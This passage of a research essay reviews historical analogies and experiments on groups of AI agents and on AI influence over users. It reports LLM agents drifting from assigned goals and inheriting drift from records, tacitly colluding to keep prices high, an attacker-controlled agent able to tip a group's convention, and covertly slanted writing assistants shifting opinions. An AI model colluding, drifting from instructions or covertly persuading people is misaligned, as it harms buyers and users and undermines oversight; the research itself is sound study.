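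But height depends on ancestry as well as food. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* estimates genetic height from ancient DNA. By that measure, European foragers were tall, and height dropped sharply with the transition to farming. Some of the short farmers may therefore have been healthy people with short ancestors. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues studied bones and DNA together in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, and still found signs that early European farmers were in relatively poor health.

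A harder problem is that marks on bone take time to form, so only people who survive an illness for a while have them. Suppose 100 children in each of two villages catch the same infection. In the weaker village, 70 die within weeks and 30 live on with marked bones. In the stronger village, 20 die within weeks and 80 live on with marked bones. Centuries later, the stronger village's cemetery will look much sicker. Archaeologists have called this the osteological paradox since 1992. McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimism to Opportunity*, report that researchers most often mention the paradox and then interpret the bones as usual.

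In *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers*, Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem by studying living people. They examined head scans of 375 Tsimane adults in the Bolivian Amazon, who grow crops, hunt and fish with little access to modern medicine. The 6% with holes in their eye sockets had weaker immune systems on several measures and a higher risk of tuberculosis. Neither these holes nor those elsewhere in the skull were associated with anaemia in the adults, although archaeologists have long treated both as signs of it.

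So early farmers probably were less healthy in many places, at least in Europe, though nobody can say by how much. Skeletons can't show why farming spread. Wells and Stock mention an older theory that populations took up farming because they had grown too large to feed themselves by foraging. If so, conquest explains less of the spread than Assadi supposes, and each hungry family may have chosen sensibly, though nobody chose the crowded, disease-ridden villages that resulted from their combined choices.

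### Forager and farmer values

Hanson thinks that farming also changed what people valued. In blog posts from 2010 and 2017, copied on a page called *Our Past*, he says foragers shared food, had plenty of time for music and stories, settled disputes by discussing them as a whole band, and disliked anyone who gave orders. Farmers, he says, worked longer at duller jobs, accepted masters and slaves, guarded their property and prized self-control.

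These habits felt unnatural, so they had to be enforced. Hanson credits belief in gods who punished wrongdoers, and the threat of expulsion, which terrified people who lived close to starvation. As industry made people richer, the fear weakened and they partly returned to forager attitudes. School and work are the main exceptions, because ranking and obedience there help produce the wealth.

Hanson's evidence for this theory is limited. For *Staying Like Foragers*, he had three language models list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, then classify each change as a move towards forager or farmer ways. Of the changes the models could classify, 37% were towards forager ways between 1400 and 1726, around 60% in each of the next two centuries, and 89% in the last one. That pattern fits the theory, but the same models both picked and classified the changes, and they were trained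 on a great deal of writing that portrays the modern West as freer and more equal than its past. Schooling and city life might also explain the trend without any inheritance from foragers. Hanson himself cites education and better communications to explain the last hundred years.

If Hanson is roughly right, the farmers' own approval of farming life is weak evidence in its favour. A man who believed that a god wanted him to work hard and obey would have endorsed the society that demanded this, but that society had taught him the belief. The partial return to forager values is more encouraging, because it suggests that some ten thousand years of pressure changed people's values without replacing them. Hanson takes little comfort from this, because he thinks that modern values face too little competition to stay practical, and that less forager-like groups, such as descendants of today's Amish,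 will probably replace the civilisation that holds them.

### States that live on oil

A government that sells oil can pay its officials and soldiers without taxing its citizens much, and pumping oil takes few workers. Political scientists call a state that lives on such income from abroad a rentier state. Rentier states come closer than any others on record to being able to do without most people's labour, so comparing them with countries that are similar except for the oil gives a rough test of how much implicit steering matters.

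Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, attempted that comparison with data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He allowed for income, the size of the Muslim population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and how democratic each state had been five years earlier. Relying on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in the mid-1990s would lower a state's democracy score by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. The theory predicts this difference because farming employs far more people, and most of the proceeds go first to them or their employers.

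Ross also looked for the reason oil has this effect. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic, and allowing for this shrank the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Low taxes may therefore explain part of the effect, but apparently not most of it. Governments can also use oil money to buy supporters or pay for more police. Ross cites the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the region had ever led people to demand that the government account for its spending. This doubt about the role of taxes matters for AI because a government that lived on revenue from AI firms would resemble an oil state most closely in not needing to tax wages.

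History is the obvious confounder, because Saudi Arabia differed from Denmark in many ways before anyone found oil there. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself over time, and a footnote in Ross's paper reports that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant with this method. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made the same kind of comparison over a much longer period. According to Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, the data went back to 1800, and Haber and Menaldo found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. When they plotted 53 resource-reliant countries one by one, eight fitted the theory, 19 showed the opposite pattern and 26 showed no clear pattern.

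Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and found a break around 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. They think this is because a handful of Western companies took most of the profit from poorer countries' oil until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

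They also object that comparing an oil state with its own past leaves out what would have happened without the oil. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries democratized further and faster. This is a good objection, but it brings back the old difficulty that the other countries may have differed in ways that had nothing to do with oil.

If the break is real, oil did little harm to accountability until governments collected the money. By analogy, AI that enriched private firms might leave a government dependent on its citizens for a long time, and the danger would come when the government could fund itself with money from those firms. The effect of oil is modest, however. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil income accounts for about 4.5% of the variation in democracy within the authoritarian producers it affects. They also cite studies finding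 that oil keeps dictatorships in place but has no average effect on democracies.

Some researchers doubt even this. Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that any such effect belongs mostly to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped new democracies last in some other regions. Latin America's oil producers, for example, became democratic after the early 1980s. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent find no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy and freedom in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* In a review of the field, Ross (2015) still sees robust evidence that petroleum helps authoritarian governments survive. Brooks and Kurtz suspect in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development* that researchers are further from agreement than they were a decade or more earlier.

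Norway is the best-known counterexample. Its fuel exports came to 13.5% of GDP in 1995, a larger share than Iran's in 1983, yet it remained a democracy. It was already rich and democratic when the oil came, and Ross's model predicts little harm in such cases. An oil field that yields $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per person starts at $800, but by only 0.16 points if it starts at $8,000. Poorer countries don't always follow the theory either. Swenson and Schmoll report in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana's huge recent oil discovery has not transformed its politics in the way the theory suggests.

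Norway's government has collected a lot of oil money and still answers to its voters. But most of Norway's economy was not oil, and Norwegians kept working and paying taxes. Norway is therefore good evidence that strong institutions can withstand a windfall, but much weaker evidence that voters could keep control of a state that didn't need their work or taxes.

### The business corporation

A company is more like an artificial collective than an oil state is, because it exists to organise work and decisions. It can own property, sign contracts and outlive its founders. Its aims can also differ from those of its members, as List and Pettit argue about groups in general.

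The law can even hold a company to an aim that its head rejects. Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends in 1916 and said he wanted to employ more people and sell cheaper cars. In 1919 Michigan's supreme court ordered his company to pay a dividend, reasoning that a business exists mainly for the profit of its shareholders.

Profit is only a proxy for usefulness. It has worked fairly well because customers can buy elsewhere, staff can resign or go to a newspaper, and lawmakers can fine a company or ban what it sells. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google decided not to renew it. If AI agents had been doing the work, managers could have replaced any that objected.

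These checks can all fail at once. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an official emissions test and cut pollution during it. Customers had no way to measure the fumes, and most of the people who breathed them were not Volkswagen customers. Engineers who knew about the software kept quiet. Regulators had relied on the test to approve the cars, and the deception emerged only after outside researchers measured the exhaust on the road.

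The East India Company had even less reason to be useful to the people under its power. It began as a trading firm, so it had to offer something people would accept in exchange. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and much of its income then came from people who couldn't refuse to pay. It kept collecting taxes during the famine of 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, told the directors that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, and that the company had still collected more in 1771 than in 1768. Parliament passed an act to regulate the company in 1773 but did not end its rule in India until 1858.

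The comparison is between one company before and after it stopped needing willing customers, and much else changed in the same years. The famine began when the rains failed. Foreign conquest may have mattered more than the corporate form, since colonial governments without shareholders also taxed starving people. Still, the company's income had largely stopped depending on whether it was useful to the people who paid it, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear from AI.

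### Human minds in every case

Bengal's tax collectors were human, and most of them did as they were told. Farming societies, oil states and companies have all relied on human minds, so they are uncertain evidence of how an artificial collective would behave.

Earlier cases may be too reassuring, because they involve rulers and companies that still depend on people. The ruler of an oil state needs soldiers who will fire on a crowd, and sometimes the soldiers refuse. A company that breaks the law has to trust its staff not to talk. The oil studies also compare states that need their citizens with states that need them somewhat less. A small effect over that range could become a large one in a state that hardly needed its citizens at all, and there are no data yet from such a state.

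They may also be too gloomy, because much of the greed came from people. Many of the East India Company's officers traded on their own account and went home rich. Agents with no private fortune to make would have been harder to bribe, and might have stopped collecting revenue if told to put lives first, though it is unclear whether anyone would have told them to.

Human minds may also have limited how far values could change. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson lists what would upset visitors from the ancient world, such as the neglect of their gods and of family lineage. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replies that most of these visitors would come to approve of much of modern life after the first shock. He says he would mostly accept a galaxy-wide civilisation with the values of China in 2000 BC. Like others who disagree with Hanson, he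 attributes this common ground to human biology.

The history of farming can't show whether machine values would stay within similar limits. If farmers' descendants did go back to some forager habits once they were rich enough, one likely reason is that they still had much the same bodies and instincts as foragers. Language models learned from human writing, nearly all of it from after farming began, and nobody knows what the models would go back to if the pressure on them eased.

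## Experiments on groups of AI agents

According to the goal drift hypothesis, groups of AI agents, like groups of people, may move away from the goals they started with. The East India Company, for example, began by trading with people in Bengal and ended up taxing them through a famine. Agents might imitate one another until a habit nobody chose spreads through the group. Competition might favour agents with some goals over agents with others. An agent might also come to value a means for its own sake, which AI researchers call intrinsification.

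A direct test would be to give a large group of AI agents one shared goal, let them work for months, and then check what they were pursuing. Laboratory studies have mostly tested parts of the hypothesis, starting with whether a single agent keeps its goal.

### One agent, one goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) put language models in charge of an imaginary investment fund. Each agent had one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the stocks on offer forced a choice between the two. News stories and emails then pushed the agent towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

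The drift score compares what an agent does with and without this pressure. If it puts 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and ran each test 20 times. After 30 rounds of trading, agents simply told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Agents simply told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" removed nearly all of the drift.

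A harder version tested for intrinsification by having the agents pursue profit as a step towards cutting emissions, and then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of profit-seeking. In 240 runs, some with 64 rounds of profit-seeking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks, though it sometimes kept a few that it should have sold. The other models also failed more often by keeping old stocks than by buying the wrong ones. A budget agent with the same weakness might fund the new council's buses but never cancel the old road contracts.

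The agents may have been copying their own past behaviour rather than coming to value profit. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking rounds with meaningless filler of the same length, most agents drifted much less. When they replaced only the agents' own replies with nonsense, the agents drifted more as the amount of nonsense grew. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so the researchers call it suggestive. If the explanation is right, clearing an agent's record might help more than restating its goal.

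### Drift that passes between agents

Newer models do much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave the profit goal to models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. These models kept to it almost perfectly for 30 rounds. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

The researchers then had each newer model take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. The instruction to maximise profit was still in place, but the record showed an agent gradually abandoning it over 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in the hardest version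 of the test, where the old record included 32 rounds of legitimately pursuing the other goal.

This is the most worrying result of the two studies for a collective, because agents in a group constantly continue one another's work. A developer could test every agent separately, find no drift, and still assemble a group in which one weak member's habits spread to the rest. But the experiment covers only one handover, so it can't show whether drift would grow or fade along a chain of many agents.

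Menon and colleagues found less inherited drift in a simulated emergency room, where only Qwen3-235B clearly failed to recover from the same kind of takeover. But they had assigned the agents the goal of ranking insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. An agent that drifted would have done what most people want a hospital to do. A low drift score therefore shows that an agent followed its instructions, and whether that helps anyone depends on what the instructions were.

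Another of their experiments comes close to the test of responsiveness. After the agent had spent 15 rounds seeking profit, the researchers replaced its standing instruction with one to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, though Claude usually switched when it reasoned first. The researchers didn't announce the change in a message, so a council that told its agents about a new policy might get better results. Menon and colleagues also warn that an agent that resists drift may be harder to correct if its goal is harmful.

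### How a group settles on a convention

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used a naming game to study imitation in whole groups. In the standard version, 24 copies of one model play. A program repeatedly picks two at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent sees only its last five games. Its instructions describe a game with one partner and never mention a group, and nothing rewards agreement across the whole group.

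Most pairs fail at first, because there are ten letters to choose from and few agents meet the same partner twice. Then one letter becomes more common, more agents succeed with it, and soon everyone uses it. Three of the four models tested reached agreement by about the fifteenth round, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of 200 reached agreement at a similar speed, and groups choosing among all 26 letters also reached agreement.

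The groups also showed preferences that their members lacked when tested alone. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M. If 25 agents each voted for M 50.8% of the time, M would win a majority only about 53% of the time, so the small difference from 50% can't explain the result.

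The preference appears in an agent's third game. In the first, agents choose each letter about equally often. In the second, nearly every agent keeps a letter that worked and drops one that failed, so the split stays about even. By the third game, some agents have failed with both letters. Those that tried M and then Q go back to M 85% of the time, while those that tried Q and then M go back to Q only 45% of the time. Overall, M's share rises to about 56%. More agents then succeed with M, and its lead grows. Testing one agent with an empty memory would not reveal this preference.

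Among the other models, Llama 3 groups chose M in all 40 runs, Llama 2 groups in 36, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups in 26. The Claude result is weak evidence of bias, because 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

Critics have suggested that the models were repeating what they had read about this well-known game. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the critics overlook the group bias and the effect of committed minorities. Reading about the game could teach a model to match its partner, but it's hard to see how it would teach a model to favour M. Ashery and colleagues also found group biases when they replaced the letters with random six-character strings, which no model is likely to have seen in an account of the game.

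This was not goal drift, because every agent was instructed throughout to earn points, and agreeing on a letter was the best way to do that. But a shared convention can affect whether a group serves people, even though it is not a shared purpose. For example, agents that handle a city's complaints might fall into the habit of closing any complaint they find unclear. Each agent would be following the same practice as the others, and residents would be worse off though nobody had chosen the rule. The naming game makes this plausible but doesn't test it, because nothing outside the game depended on the letter.

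### Overturning a convention

Once a group had agreed on one letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other, to find the smallest number needed to make the rest of the group switch.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
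| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any outside push. The numbers are rough because each comes from ten runs, or three for Llama 3. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes a similar experiment with people, in which ten groups agreed on a name and were then joined by computer players that kept using a different one. The computer players made up 15% to 35% of the group. Ashery and colleagues put the human tipping point at about 25%, but the tipping point for machine groups varied with the model and the letter the group was already using.

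A tipping point of one agent in 48 is a security problem, because an attacker who controlled that agent could change the whole group's behavior. A tipping point of ten in 24 makes the group harder to redirect, because if a council gave new instructions to only a few agents, the other agents might influence them to return to their old behavior. However, the council could instruct every agent at once, which a reformer in a human society could not do.

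### Agents working for rival firms

The agents in the naming game all gained from agreeing, and nobody else lost, but when agents sell things, agreement among them can cost buyers money. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had two copies of a model run rival firms that each chose how much to make of two products. The price of a product was 100 minus half the total quantity on sale. In the main version, the first firm could make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and the second firm had the opposite costs. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit. They played 50 rounds and could not communicate.

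These numbers imply the following outcomes per round. Buyers' gain is what a product is worth to them minus what they pay.

| | Price of each product | Profit of each firm | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 63 | 1,444 | 2,689 |
| Each firm sells one product at the most profitable price | 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

Splitting the market therefore earns the two firms a combined 711 more and costs buyers 889. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of one product, and buyers gained 73% of what they would have gained under competition, compared with 67% in the second row of the table. Neither firm returned to the market it had left, although returning would have been profitable in the short run. One agent's notes included a reminder to watch for retaliation.

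The evidence for harm is less uniform than this run suggests. Many of the six models tested divided the market, but only a few limited output enough to hurt buyers, and a firm that specializes in what it makes cheaply may simply be efficient. The prompt also included a statement that making little or none of a product could be justified, which hinted at the strategy the agents took.

Other researchers have agents set prices instead of quantities. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which two GPT-4 agents competed for 300 rounds and soon charged more than the competitive price. Prices were higher when the prompt stressed protecting long-run profit than when it mentioned that undercutting a rival wins sales. Fish and colleagues then went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with worries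 about starting a price war, and found that it charged more. Fear of retaliation, or at least text expressing it, therefore seems to contribute to the high prices. The effect was weaker when Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the long-run profit prompt and 29% with the undercutting prompt.

Experiments with only two agents in a simple market may overstate how easily agents collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent had instructions to maximise profit over a long period.

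| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) found that having four sellers in a market does not reliably protect buyers. The experiments ran four-seller markets for 200 rounds, using the cheapest current model from each of four providers. When all four sellers charged the price that maximized their joint profit, one could raise its own profit for a round from 0.20 to 0.34 by undercutting the others. Even so, four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, and four copies of a Gemini model captured 72%. Four DeepSeek agents captured 24%. Four copies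 of GPT-5 nano captured none, because they raised prices so far that they lost too many buyers.

Using different models does not reliably prevent collusion either. In Lee's experiment, mixing providers made some markets less collusive and others more so. Only the market with one seller from each provider was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Keppo and colleagues found that language models failed to sustain high prices against a simpler kind of learning program, apparently because neither could interpret the other's moves. These mixed results mean that suppliers' agents might keep the city's tender prices high without exchanging a message, even if the suppliers bought the agents from different companies.

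It is unclear whether the law could stop them. Regulators treat an agreement to divide a market as illegal, but Lee notes that antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and these agents never made one. In experiments, penalties worked better than warnings. In Garra's experiment, a warning in the prompt lowered prices somewhat, while expected damages that rose with the overcharge brought them close to the competitive level. A new seller that entered at random pushed prices lower still. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* also found that an outside enforcement system reduced collusion, while a prohibition in the prompt did not. That supports the case Evans and colleagues make for governing agents through institutions, provided that the enforcer is independent of the sellers.

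All these agents kept to the goal they were given. They served the firms that used them, at least when prices settled, and the people who lost out were those whose purposes weren't in the instructions. So even if every agent in a society obeyed perfectly, the agents together could still work against most of the society's members.

### Several voices in one model

Agreement harms buyers in these markets, and it can also stop a group from finding the right answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is the source of Evans and colleagues' claim that reasoning models argue with themselves. It compared the working notes of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with those of similar models not trained to reason at length, on 8,262 problems in mathematics, science and logic. Another AI system marked where the notes contained questions and answers,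 changes of perspective, conflicts between views, or attempts to reconcile those views.

Kim and colleagues found that, after controlling for length, DeepSeek-R1's notes were 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. Both features were most common on hard problems. On one chemistry question, DeepSeek-R1's notes contained repeated objections to its own reasoning, while its counterpart's contained none and led to a wrong answer.

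Training experiments give better evidence that the arguing helps. When the researchers rewarded small models only for correct, properly formatted answers, the models' outputs came to include more self-questioning. Models first trained on dialogues also improved faster than models first trained on monologues, especially early on.

The structure of a group can improve its accuracy, even when the group exists only in one model's notes. Separate agents might gain less, since the voices in those notes share one set of weights and one task, and none of them works for a rival. The training also used an answer key, so it rewarded objections that led to the right answer, whereas the naming game had no right answer and rewarded agreement. A group of agents that sets a city's budget may be closer to the naming game, since there is no answer key for how much to spend on libraries.

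### From small games to large groups

In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody has yet built a full society of AI agents. They say this requires independent objectives, shared rules, real autonomy, and enough members in sustained contact to produce complex behaviour. They judge that the naming game falls short on objectives and complexity, partly because its agents are so alike. The market experiments have rival objectives but only two to five sellers. Neither setting gives agents as much freedom as those on Moltbook or in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had.

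These numbers are also not a reliable forecast for current models. The naming game used models from 2024 or earlier, and the newest models in the drift tests date from 2025. Results have also varied considerably between models. The drift seen in GPT-4o mini was almost absent in its successors until they inherited its records, and the share of agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from none to two-thirds, depending on the model.

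Better models could change the results in either direction. An agent that reasons well may be more likely to spot an inherited mistake, as several did in the trading simulation, but it may also realize sooner that its firm earns more if no firm cuts prices. Arike and colleagues thought their test was already too easy for the best model they tried, and advised against using it to compare future models.

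## Experiments on people who let AI think for them

A group of AI agents could do exactly what people ask and still change what people ask for. Suppose a councillor has an AI system help with every budget speech for a year. By the end, she may have lost a skill, such as estimating what a clinic costs. Her opinions may have changed, so that she now thinks the library is poor value for money. Or her values may have changed, so that she cares less about the people who use the library.

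Practice can restore a lost skill, and new facts can reverse a changed opinion, but people whose values have changed may see no reason to want the old ones back. Only a change in values is value drift in the strict sense, and experimenters have measured it less than changes in skill or opinion.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment on how AI writing help affects opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with hidden instructions to argue one side. Whenever a writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word or ignore.

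The task took about six minutes. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted it by 0.19 the other way. A shift of 0.2 would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 58th percentile.

Laziness explains only part of this. People wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the assistant's side. They leaned that way from the first sentence, so the assistant probably didn't win them over gradually with good arguments. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer what they think from what they write. Afterwards, the researchers also asked participants what they had believed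 before they started. The assistant had shifted those answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations, so some people may have misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers ran a follow-up that didn't rely on memory. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which involved 2,582 people in all. In one, people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some received slanted suggestions as they typed, while others read a list of the AI system's arguments beforehand. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did. Opinions also moved among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. In the other, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance, then had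 them write about the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the AI system's side.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers a possible explanation, based on interviews with 19 writers and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading and judging the assistant's suggestions became a central part of the work and took time away from coming up with ideas. The writers felt in full control because they could edit anything. They did control the text, but the suggestions strongly influenced what they considered.

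### Whether warnings help

In the follow-up's second experiment, the researchers told some people beforehand that the assistant was biased and others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told Scientific American. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

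A more pointed warning worked better in a different setting. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the view most economists hold. Without a warning, 34.4% of people reversed their view. Other participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. Of these, 22.1% reversed their view, and their average change in opinion was 28% smaller. They also wrote more and argued harder.

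These people knew they were in an argument and now had a reason to resist. The plainer warning may have failed because people who glance at a grey phrase while typing aren't arguing with anyone. But the warning that worked also made people cling to beliefs that most economists reject. Suspicion of a budget system could likewise protect residents from flattering summaries but also stop them believing accurate ones.

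### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Most persuasion experiments pay people to discuss a topic that the researchers chose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) let people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants kept an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

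Eight weeks of hints moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hints would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by about 21.

One reason for the gap is that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the service. The hints were also brief, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But rarity doesn't fully explain the gap, because people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, yet their views shifted no more. Users who received the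 hints also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

This is reassuring about chatbots that people use for recipes and spreadsheets, but less so about a city's budget agents, because every budget summary or speech an AI drafts gives it a chance to influence opinion. Residents who disliked the summaries also couldn't switch to another city's system as easily as they could switch chatbots. In a smaller test that comes closer to this case, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the shift was still 0.10 standard deviations.

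### Changing a verdict or changing a value

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tried to measure values rather than opinions on basic income or social media. They define values as goals that carry over from one situation to another and matter more or less than other goals. For example, someone offered a better job in another city may care about both the job and a partner who wants to stay, and her values show in how much weight she gives each.

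In each of three rounds, the 200 participants read a real person's dilemma, wrote advice and filled in a standard questionnaire about what mattered to them. In the second round, 150 of them first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed text made from the same models' output. The models had instructions not to recommend a decision or promote any value. Even so, people who talked with a model gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third round, which involved no AI.

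The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time spent thinking may explain some of the effect. People's stated concern for others barely fell, but they gave more importance to their own advancement. This increase faded within minutes, so the experiment probably changed which values were on people's minds rather than the values themselves. That can still affect a decision made in those minutes. A councillor who consulted a model just before every vote might vote a little differently each time, even though a questionnaire on her day off would show no change in her values.

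*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes a bolder claim in its title. On a nine-point scale, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how wrong various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of these acts with a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings, and four with a neutral chatbot. The first chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. The high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.1, and were 7.0 two weeks later. The low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot didn't change significantly.

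Two weeks is a long time for the effect of such a brief conversation to last. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer again, so the chatbot might not have caused the lasting change. Teng and colleagues say that further checks ruled this out. The neutral scenes are weak evidence either way because their ratings averaged 5.4, so high ratings drifting down and low ones drifting up could have cancelled out.

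Even if the effect is real, it concerns judgments about particular scenes. Someone who becomes more lenient toward one manager may have accepted an excuse and still value fairness as much as before. The same chatbot made people stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, which looks more like changed opinions than a change in a general value. The effects on how severely people wanted to punish the offenders were also inconsistent.

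### Better with AI, worse without it

Experiments on skill usually compare people who have used AI with people who haven't, after the AI is removed. In a study of about a thousand high-school students, Bastani and colleagues gave some of them access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), those students did 48% better on the practice problems than students without it, then 17% worse on an exam that everyone took unaided. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar, smaller effect among 585 people working on fractions. After the AI was removed, those who had used it solved 71% of the last few problems, compared with 77% for those who had never had it.

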